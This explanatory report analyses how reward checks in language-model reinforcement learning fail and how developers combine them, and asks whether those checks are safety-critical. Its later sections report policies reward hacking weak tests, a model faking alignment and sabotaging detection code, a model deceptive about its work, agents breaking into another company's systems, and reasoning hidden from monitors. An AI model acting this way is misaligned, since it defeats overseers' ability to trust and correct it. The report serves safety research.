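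This result is consistent with Zhang's. Listing the examples passes on every problem and is easier than finding a rule, so each success makes the same strategy more likely on the next problem. But the bugs that MBPP's tests miss differ from problem to problem. On the problem with the most such bugs, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A correct program also earns the same reward as a buggy one that passes, so the reward does not favor the bug. However, Zhang's models were small and trained briefly, and a larger model might find a strategy that works across many weak test suites.

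### Rules, models and hybrids

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rules and trained models as verifiers on mathematics. The rule-based verifiers had near-perfect precision but weaker recall, as low as 78% on the hardest dataset. Their recall was lower on answers from strong models than on answers from weak ones, so a rule is likely to reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

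A language model can recognise more forms of a right answer than a rule can. Huang and colleagues built hybrids in which a rule judges each answer first and a language model rechecks the ones the rule rejects. On fixed data, one hybrid kept precision above 98% and raised recall by about 3 points. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained using the rule alone averaged 55.1% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 58.3% when trained using a hybrid with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model. Part of that difference comes from how a rule grades the benchmarks. When GPT-4o graded the answers instead, the scores were 58.4% and 60.4%.

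Next they trained the small verifier further on checking answers. On the answers that the rule rejects, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it became a worse reward. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped, but GPT-4o's assessment of the policy did not. The policy had learned to submit meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, and its accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. Training with the original verifier produced no such divergence.

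Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of misleading answer. The original verifier accepted 21.7% of answers with a misleading opening, and the improved one accepted 35.0%. Two verifiers that output a verdict without written reasoning were far more robust, accepting about 1% or less of the main kinds of misleading answer. But robustness does not guarantee a large gain. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier improved on a rule-based reward by only 0.8 points.

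Gupta and Joshi also cite a run in which a policy trained against a language-model judge came to write the same stock phrase in 94% of its outputs, although nobody had planted that phrase as a trigger. Rules seem safer where answers have a few standard forms, because their false rejections mostly just slow learning. Where correct answers vary too much for a rule, a model judge can provide a signal that the policy would otherwise lack, but the judge's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to how long it will stay reliable during training.

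HERO, a method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, limits how much a trained model can affect the reward. On 250 problems with answers that are hard to check, the best rule had a precision of 100% and a recall of 68.4%, while a reward model at its most lenient threshold had 67.7% and 91.7%. HERO uses the rule to split the answers into two groups and the reward model to rank the answers within each group:

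- rejected by the rule: reward = −α + 2αs
- accepted by the rule: reward = (1 − β) + 2βs

Here s is the reward model's score, rescaled from 0 to 1 within the group, and α and β set how widely the rewards can vary. If both are 0.1, answers that the rule rejects receive between −0.1 and 0.1, and answers that it accepts receive between 0.9 and 1.1. A rejected answer therefore can't receive a higher reward than an accepted one, even if the reward model scores it highly.

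Under HERO, a correct answer that the rule rejects for its unusual form can't score higher than one the rule accepts. Suppose the rule accepts two answers, which get rewards of 1.1 and 0.9, and rejects two, which get 0.1 and −0.1. Even if the answer with a reward of 0.1 is correct, its advantage is −0.78. HERO helps with such answers mainly when the rule rejects the whole group, because the policy can then learn from the reward model's ranking. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between the rewards, and the policy can exploit the reward model's faults on those prompts.

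On hard-to-check test problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The rule appears to be one with a recall of only 38.6%, so a better rule might have closed some of the gap.

### Whether the lesson applies to toxicity filters

None of these experiments trained a policy against a toxicity classifier, and Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes does not include one. Applying their results to toxicity filters is therefore an inference, but it has some support because these filters' errors depend on features that a policy can learn. For example, veiled insults pass more often than open ones, and refusal phrases can make a guard model label harmful text as harmless.

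It is less clear that a policy would exploit those errors. In the arithmetic task, a trigger word earns a reward that the policy could otherwise get only by calculating correctly. If a toxicity filter provides the whole reward, a friendly comment earns as much as a veiled insult and is no harder to write, so the insult has no advantage in training. But if another part of the reward favours harmful content, harmful answers that the filter misses earn the highest total reward. This could happen when a preference model gives high scores to detailed answers to dangerous requests.

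Systematic false rejections may do more harm in toxicity filtering than in mathematics. When Qwen3 avoided them by answering math problems in Chinese, its answers were still correct. If a toxicity filter wrongly flags text that mentions gay people, a policy may avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning gay people.

The human ratings of Quark, described earlier, come closest to a direct test of whether a policy exploits a filter's errors. They suggest that training with Perspective's scores reduced the toxicity that people could see, but they did not measure whether Perspective missed a growing share of the toxic text that remained. To find out, researchers could train a policy against one filter and, at several stages of training, have people label a sample of the outputs that pass it. If the toxic share of those outputs rose while the filter's scores improved, the policy would be exploiting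 the filter.

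## Combining several checks into one reward

Most rewards have several components. For example, DeepSeek-R1's developers add a format score to an accuracy score, and a chatbot's developer may combine a toxicity filter with a preference model that scores helpfulness. How developers combine the scores determines whether a helpful but toxic answer can still get a higher reward than a harmless one.

Suppose a preference model scores helpfulness from 0 to 10. One answer scores 9 but is toxic, and the filter flags it. Another scores 5, and the filter passes it. Let h be the helpfulness score, and let t be 1 if the filter flags the answer and 0 otherwise.

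### Four ways to combine scores

A weighted sum subtracts a fixed penalty w for a flag:

R = h − wt

With a penalty of 3, the toxic answer earns 6 and the harmless one 5, so training still favours the toxic answer. The penalty must exceed 4 to reverse their order, and 10 to guarantee that no flagged answer outscores an unflagged one.

With a gate, failing one check overrides everything else:

R = h if t = 0, and 0 if t = 1

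The toxic answer now earns 0, but some gates are harsher. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) gives −1 to any stretch of a model's work that contains a fatal error, such as a fabricated fact, however good the rest is.

A cap limits what a flagged answer can earn to some value c:

R = h if t = 0, and the lower of h and c if t = 1

A cap c limits the reward that a flagged answer can earn. If c is 4, a toxic answer with a helpfulness score above 4 earns only 4, so it ranks below a harmless answer that scores higher than 4. A flagged answer with a helpfulness score of 3 still earns 3. The hybrid reward in the Qwen3Guard experiment uses this kind of cap, set at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals.

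A constraint limits the share of outputs that the filter may flag, and training seeks the highest average helpfulness within that limit, d. The usual method is a weighted sum with an adjustable penalty, called a multiplier and written λ:

R = h − λt

new λ = λ + η × (share of outputs flagged − d), but never below 0

Here η sets how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose λ starts at 3, η is 1, the limit is 1%, and the filter flags 30% of outputs. Each update adds 0.29 to λ, so after four updates λ is 4.16 and the reward for the toxic answer is 4.84, slightly less than for the harmless one. If the share of flagged outputs later falls below 1%, λ falls too.

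The last column of the table shows what the harmless answer would earn if the filter flagged it by mistake.

| Rule | Toxic answer (9) | Harmless answer (5) | Harmless answer, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Gate | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cap, c = 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Constraint, once λ = 4.16 | 4.84 | 5 | 0.84 |

### Precise and imprecise checks

A gate turns every false rejection into a full penalty, so it suits checks that rarely reject good outputs. A parser is a good candidate when another program has to read the output.

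A toxicity filter makes a poor gate on topics where it often flags harmless text. Suppose it flags 90% of harmless answers about some minority, and that these answers score 5 for helpfulness, while a refusal scores 1 and is never flagged. Under the gate, answering earns 0.5 on average and refusing earns 1, so the policy learns to refuse. With a penalty of 3 instead, answering earns 2.3 on average and the policy keeps answering. But the same penalty left the toxic answer ahead, 6 to 5, in the earlier example. A developer who uses a fixed penalty with an imprecise filter therefore has to decide whether it is worse to favor toxic answers or to discourage harmless ones.

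The cap avoids this choice only if the harmless answer scores above 4. In this example it does, and answering would earn 4.1 while the toxic answer would still lose. On a prompt where the best harmless answer scores 3, a toxic answer capped at 4 wins.

When the filter has low recall, a weighted sum needs a larger penalty. If the filter catches a share r of toxic answers and flags a share f of harmless ones, the harmless answer earns more on average when w(r − f), the penalty times Youden's index, is greater than 4. With f at 2%, a penalty of 4.6 is enough if r is 90%, but it has to be about 10.6 if r is 40%. A gate has no penalty to raise, and at 40% recall the toxic answer would still earn more on average, 5.4 against 4.9. A large penalty makes up for misses only if they are random. If the filter always misses veiled insults, t is 0 for all of them, and none of the four rules reduces their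 reward.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's softer gate for GPT-5, a reward that multiplies helpfulness by a safety score s. The score is 1 for full compliance with the safety policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for borderline cases. A borderline answer with a helpfulness of 9 would score 4.5 if s were 0.5, which is below our harmless answer, and 5.4 if s were 0.6, which is above it. A small error in s therefore reduces the reward slightly instead of removing all of it. A refusal that gives reasons and offers safe alternatives also counts as helpful, so the model can get some reward on requests it should not fulfil.

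In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, this training produced safer answers than refusal training on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers on the rest. The two models differed in their whole training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares multiplying with a hard gate as ways to combine the main reward with one that favours short answers. The two methods are equivalent when the main reward is 1 or 0. When a reward model gave a continuous score, gates at several thresholds made answers too short and did worse than multiplying.

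### Rule-Based Rewards and rubrics

The weights in a sum can come from guesswork, but they can also come from examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an early system at OpenAI that fitted them. The developers broke a policy on unsafe requests into propositions about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The reward was

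R = preference model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and n was between 18 and 23, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy.

To fit the weights, the developers generated four responses of known quality to each prompt. For each pair with a better and a worse response, they minimised the loss

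max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

For our two answers, the loss is max(0, 1 + (9 − w) − 5), or max(0, 5 − w). Minimizing it raises the penalty to 5, which puts the harmless answer ahead by 1. This assumes that the grader gives the toxic answer a 100% probability of being toxic. If the probability is only 60%, the penalty shrinks to 3 and the toxic answer leads 6 to 5 again.

Fitting took minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the developers used to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for the next largest. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests.

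The table gives the results of a human evaluation, in percent. The F1 score here combines the first two columns.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Plus Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The lead over the model without safety training is small, given standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points and only 70 prompts that called for a brief refusal. The difference is much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, an outside guard model, rated 85.7% of responses safe for the model without safety training, 95.2% for the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards, and 98.8% for the model trained with human labels. So the human labels produced the safest model and the most over-refusal. An earlier version of the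 human-label model had refused every safe request in the evaluation, because too few of its training examples marked such refusals as bad.

Mu and colleagues applied the same propositions to every request of a given kind. The rubric-based rewards of 2025 and 2026 instead give each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, which a language model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, and that rubrics extend training with such rewards to open-ended questions. *RUBAS* (2026) uses rubrics for agent safety, with separate criteria for the choice of tool, its inputs and the final response.

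The standard formula adds up the weights of the criteria that a response meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose harmlessness has a weight of 5 and four points of content have a weight of 2 each. A toxic answer that covers all four points scores 8/13, or 0.62, while a harmless answer that covers one scores 7/13, or 0.54. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this trade a form of reward hacking, and considers groups of criteria that earn credit only if the response meets all of them. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to 0 if a response violates any criterion written to prevent hacking. Both methods add an all-or-nothing condition to the weighted sum. Weighted sums are still used, however. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds up several safety scores and reports the best results when three of them have equal weights.

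Gates do not help with qualities that no criterion mentions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy whose rubric scores rose under strong graders while its answers became less accurate, relevant and concise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the grader preferred this policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including some statement, so longer answers with more claims scored better. Stock advice to consult a doctor could satisfy some of the safety criteria.

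### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a constraint to handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators ranked answers separately for each, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model scores harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below 0.

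The researchers wanted a cost of at most 0 for every answer. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, which rises while the constraint is violated. According to *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, the helpfulness and cost terms are both divided by 1 + λ, so when λ is 4, helpfulness has 20% of the weight and cost has 80%.

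After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. The constraint alone does not explain the improvement, because each round brought new preference data and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence of the constraint's effect. Weights of 0.5 or less traded harmlessness for helpfulness, weights of 5 or more did the reverse, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

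A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give some seriously harmful answers. If the limit d is 0, nine answers with a cost of −2 offset one with a cost of 18. Limiting the share of flagged answers avoids this, because every flag counts the same. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a successor, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

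An imprecise filter also causes problems when it is used as a constraint. If the filter flags 2% of harmless answers and the limit is 1%, even a policy that never writes anything toxic breaks the limit. The multiplier then keeps rising until the policy avoids the harmless text that the filter flags. If the limit is 3% and the filter catches 90% of toxic answers, the policy can meet the constraint while about 1.1% of its answers are toxic. So a constraint can work with an imprecise filter, but the developer has to know the filter's false-flag rate and set the limit above it.

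### Group normalisation and GDPO

GRPO changes what these rules do, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains only our two answers, they earn 9 and 5 without a penalty, and the advantages are +1 for the toxic answer and −1 for the harmless one. A penalty of 3 lowers the toxic answer's reward to 6 but leaves the advantages unchanged. Any penalty below 4 has no effect, and any penalty above 4 switches the signs. In larger groups, the advantages change more gradually as the penalty increases.

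Adding scores before normalising them discards information about which check an output passed. Suppose a format check and a safety check each score an output 1 or 0. A well-formed toxic output and a malformed harmless one both total 1, so they receive the same advantage.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results:

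A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁)/(standard deviation of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂)/(standard deviation of r₂) + …

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. The table compares the two methods before that step, for a group of eight with equal weights.

| Number of outputs | Format | Safety | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | pass | pass | +1.29 | +1.38 |
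| 4 | pass | fail | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| 1 | fail | pass | −0.77 | −1.65 |

GDPO gives the two kinds of failure different penalties, but here it penalises the malformed harmless output more than the toxic ones. This is because only one output failed the format check, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies rare failures. If seven outputs were safe and one was toxic, the toxic one would get the larger penalty. That helps if the toxicity flag is correct, but most flags are wrong when toxic text is rare.

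GDPO does not always break ties either. In one of the paper's examples, two of three outputs pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. The normalised scores are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for the first check and the opposite for the second, so with equal weights they cancel, although the paper claims that GDPO gives these outputs non-zero advantages.

GDPO still did better overall in the experiments. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to call tools, with rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs with the right format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the right format.

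In the mathematics experiments, the second reward was for staying within 4,000 tokens. A small DeepSeek model scored 29.4% on AIME problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO's advantage was shortening the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five test sets, although the paper describes GDPO as consistently better. With three rewards on coding problems, programs from the two methods passed about the same number of tests, and GDPO's had fewer bugs.

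The same experiments compared lowering the weight of the length reward with gating it, so that only correct answers could earn it. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones. Gating worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

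Sources disagree about normalising each reward separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that it kept accuracy near its peak during training, whereas with a plain sum the reward that varied most dominated and accuracy drifted down. *What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts with variants of GDPO and recommends gating minor rewards behind correctness instead. Its evidence is a summary of run logs, and one of the four runs ran out of memory, but it plausibly attributes the failures to correctness being only one of five separately normalised rewards.

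Normalising each reward separately can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small standard deviation makes updates noisier. When a classifier's score is simply added to a correctness reward of 1 or 0, tiny differences between its scores for harmless outputs hardly matter. If the developer normalises the two rewards separately and weights them equally, those differences count as much as correctness, unless the classifier's score is first turned into a threshold reward.

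Separate normalisation has a clearer benefit when the weights change during training. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that if GRPO normalises the combined reward, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weight of every other component. They instead normalise each component before applying the multipliers. For our two answers, the toxic one's advantage is then the helpfulness weight minus the constraint weight, so it falls smoothly as the constraint weight rises instead of switching from +1 to −1. This method satisfied the constraints better without losing performance in a grid game, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. None of the three tasks used a toxicity filter, whose errors would distort the measured rate of violations.

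## Are these checks safety-critical components?

Engineers call a part safety-critical if its failure can lead to harm. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, describes IEC 61508 as probably the most widely accepted generic standard on functional safety. The standard uses the term "safety-related" instead. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* (2025) defines a safety-related system as all the hardware, software and people that carry out a safety function whose failure would significantly increase the risk to people or the environment. The *IEC61508 Guide* explains that a safety function keeps risk at an accepted level, and that engineers derive its requirements from a hazard analysis.

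If a gas boiler's fuel meter fails, the owner gets the wrong bill, so the meter is important but not critical. If the thermostat sticks, the water keeps heating until a relief valve opens, and if the valve sticks too, the boiler may burst. The valve is the last line of defence, but the thermostat is also critical, even though the valve usually prevents harm when the thermostat fails. An ILO Encyclopaedia article on a draft of the standard lists control-system failures that trigger other dangerous events among those the standard should prevent.

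A reward check is safety-critical if its failure would significantly raise the risk that the trained model harms someone, given the other safeguards around the model. A developer who uses a toxicity filter as a reward relies on it to keep abusive text rare. Unit tests are meant to make the model better at programming, but their failure could still create a danger.

The argument that some reward checks meet this definition has four premises:

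- the check's verdicts steer the updates;
- its errors persist in the weights;
- ordinary training curves do not reveal them;
- later safeguards do not reliably catch them.

### Steering the updates

A bug at OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of how closely a policy follows its reward. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and training raised

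R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score and the second term is the usual penalty for drifting, with π and ρ as the continuation's probabilities under the policy and the original model.

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward R. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because it also rewards the policy for drifting away from English. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, so the two reversals cancelled out for that term. Training therefore raised −r − β log(π/ρ), which pushed the policy toward the worst-rated text that still read naturally.

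The paper's formula for the best possible policy shows how strong this effect can be. That policy produces each continuation with probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β) if the sign is correct, and to ρ × e^(−r/β) if it is reversed. Suppose an innocent continuation scores 1 and an obscene one −2, β is 0.3, and the original model produces the obscene continuation 1 time in 1,000. With the reversed sign, the best policy produces it 96% of the time.

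The labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was happy. The model therefore learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a run.

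The reward in that experiment came from a learned preference model, and the fault was in the code around it. The same bug would be equally damaging with a toxicity filter or a proof checker, because reversing the sign of a perfect check gives it a Youden's index of −1.

Most faults are less complete. The premise holds only for errors that recur on outputs the policy produces, and only if the component has enough weight to affect how those outputs are ranked.

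### Persistence in the weights

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, studies what else a model learns when it cheats on a check. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through either synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where such cheating was possible.

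At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its results on tests of quite different misbehaviour got sharply worse. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts, although the reward required neither behaviour.

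The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it acts through tools. The safety training removed the fault's effects only in settings that resembled its prompts.

Three measures did work. Two were preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied. The third, inoculation prompting, added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is that cheating without permission is a kind of disobedience, so rewarding it reinforces disobedience more generally, while a model that cheats with permission is still following instructions.

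The study shows that an error in a test suite can become a safety problem, but not how often it does, because the researchers told the model about the exploits and chose environments where those exploits worked. The same exploits did much less harm under inoculation prompting, which changes the prompt, so the outcome does not depend on the faulty check alone.

A developer can also discard the weights. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests, and according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it hopes to start new reinforcement learning runs from the same base model. Restarting this way removes whatever the cancelled version learned, unless that version has already written training data or graded other models. OpenAI seems to have this risk in mind. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the company recommends that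 developers be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model and undo the effects.

### What training curves show

During a run, developers usually watch the average reward, the drift from the reference model and the length of outputs. They can't detect a check's errors from the reward curve, because the same check produces it. Some of the arithmetic models described earlier collapsed while earning nearly full reward. The drift measure would have been little help with OpenAI's reversed sign, because the drift penalty was still working and the text was fluent.

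Careful developers don't rely on reward curves alone. A sudden jump in reward is a warning, and a second, independent check can show whether the policy has improved. But that check has to cover the right behaviour. Chat-style tests alone would have shown nothing wrong with Anthropic's misaligned model after its safety training.

### Run-time filters and release tests

The most serious objection to calling these checks safety-critical is that a reward check is only one safeguard among several. A run-time filter can block a toxic answer whatever the model has learned, and a developer can test a model before release. Such tests can work. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, they showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

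Tests can miss rare behaviour, though. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, trained two models to reason about a written specification against scheming before acting. Covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other. Rare but serious failures remained. If a model misbehaves in 0.3% of tasks, a developer who runs 200 independent tests has a 55% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

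Models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI warns that greater awareness of this may have confounded these results, and reports in a later post on situational awareness that such awareness has already influenced behavioural tests of alignment.

A run-time filter adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the reward. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 harmful answers and a guard model misses 100 of them. Training against that guard eliminates the 900 it flags and leaves the rest. If the developer puts the same guard between the policy and its users, all 100 get through. A different guard that also misses 10%, but independently, would let through only 10. A real second guard would probably let through a number between 10 and 100, because guards' training data often comes from similar sources.

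Models that use tools can also do harm before release testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October. A chatbot that writes insults during training doesn't pose this problem, because nobody outside the company reads them.

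### Which checks qualify

Most errors in reward checks make a model less useful without making it dangerous. For example, a verifier that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" wastes some computing time. Applying nuclear-plant safety procedures to every string comparison would be excessive, and hazard analysis does not require it, because it classifies a component by the effects its failure can have.

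| Reward check | What its failure could do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Style linter | The model writes untidy code | Important at most |
| Answer checker for school algebra | The model learns more slowly or gives some wrong answers | Usually important only |
| Guard model, with an independent run-time guard behind it | The model writes harmful answers, and some reach users | Critical |
| Toxicity filter, with no run-time filter behind it | Abusive text reaches users | Critical, and the last line of defence |
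| Unit tests for an agent that can run commands | The model learns to cheat, and may misbehave in other tasks | Critical if the agent has real access |

Whether a check is safety-critical depends on its use as well as the check itself. If an algebra checker helps train a model that calculates drug doses, the wrong answers it accepts could lead to someone being injured. A static analyser may be only a quality check for a student's exercises, but a vulnerability it misses matters far more in software that runs a hospital.

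### Failure rates under optimisation

Another objection is that safety engineering assumes stable failure rates, which reward checks do not have. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the speaker analyses random failures using the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If a relief valve sticks on one demand in 1,000, an engineer can use that figure in a calculation, because the boiler's pressure is no more likely to rise when the valve would stick. Training, however, favours outputs that a check wrongly accepts, so a miss rate measured beforehand may be far too low by the end.

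The objection is right about the numbers, but IEC 61508 does not use failure rates for every kind of fault. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. The podcast speaker leaves systematic failures to management systems. The standard also has a measure called systematic capability, which iTeh's *IEC 61508-4:2010* describes as confidence that an element meets its required integrity level, with an emphasis on avoiding and controlling systematic faults. A reward check could go through a similar process without anyone claiming to know its failure rate.

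That process still requires engineers to know the conditions under which a part will operate. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers argue for a system's safety only under specified conditions, called its operational design domain. For a reward check, those conditions are the policy's outputs, which change with every update.

Hardware standards also distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* counts spurious operation of a safety function, such as a relief valve opening too early, as a safe failure. The nearest equivalent in a reward is a false rejection, which is not always safe. A filter that flags sound answers about overdoses can teach a model to refuse to answer people who urgently need that information.

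### Safety cases for training

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, developers collect this kind of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition that also covers training.

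The difference matters for reward checks because of what Long calls the system boundary, the line between the system under assurance and its environment. If engineers draw the boundary around the finished model, the reward check falls outside it, since the check stops running when training ends. The check has shaped the model, but nobody has to show that it worked. If engineers draw the boundary around the training pipeline, they have to examine the check too.

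OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because new capabilities make safety arguments harder for AI models than for aircraft or reactors.

Several of OpenAI's guidelines concern the reward directly. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding hacks, clean training datasets with agents and manual review, and tune graders to penalise models that try to exploit a test environment. It also recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds beyond which a run can't go ahead. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so deployment needs separate arguments.

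IT之家 reports other recommendations, including that several senior managers, each with the power of veto, should review each safety case, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. An automatic pause would have helped in 2019, when everyone responsible was asleep, but only if something had raised an alert.

OpenAI is also letting outsiders examine its training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess, among other claims, whether training avoided incentivising subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. To test that claim, Apollo will have to ask what the reward components favoured.

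Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects companies under commercial pressure to continue as before, with safety cases serving as a stamp of approval. He also objects to waiting until deployment to make the case, an objection that safety cases for training partly answer. His doubt about whole models seems well founded, but the claim that a particular check rejects a particular exploit is much narrower, and engineers can test it.

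### Scoring the reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward can score this text too. OpenAI recommends keeping the reasoning out of automated graders' input, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that such monitoring works because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

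Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a programming task and all of them pass the tests. Five cheat and admit it in their reasoning, two cheat without mentioning it, and one is honest. If the grader reads the reasoning and gives 0 for an admission, the five open cheats each get an advantage of −0.77, while the two silent cheats and the honest attempt each get +1.29. Training then makes both silent cheating and honest work more likely. If the grader can't see the reasoning, all eight attempts earn 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group. But a monitor can still find the five admissions, and the developers can repair the tests.

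Experiments support this concern. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough training, the model kept cheating, but the intention no longer appeared in its reasoning.

Other developers do score the reasoning. The Qwen3Guard rewards covered both the reasoning and the answer. That makes sense for an open model, because anyone who runs it can read its reasoning, where instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous as in the answer. DeepSeek-R1's language reward was meant to make the reasoning readable, and the solver reward of Ali and colleagues was meant to make it logically sound.

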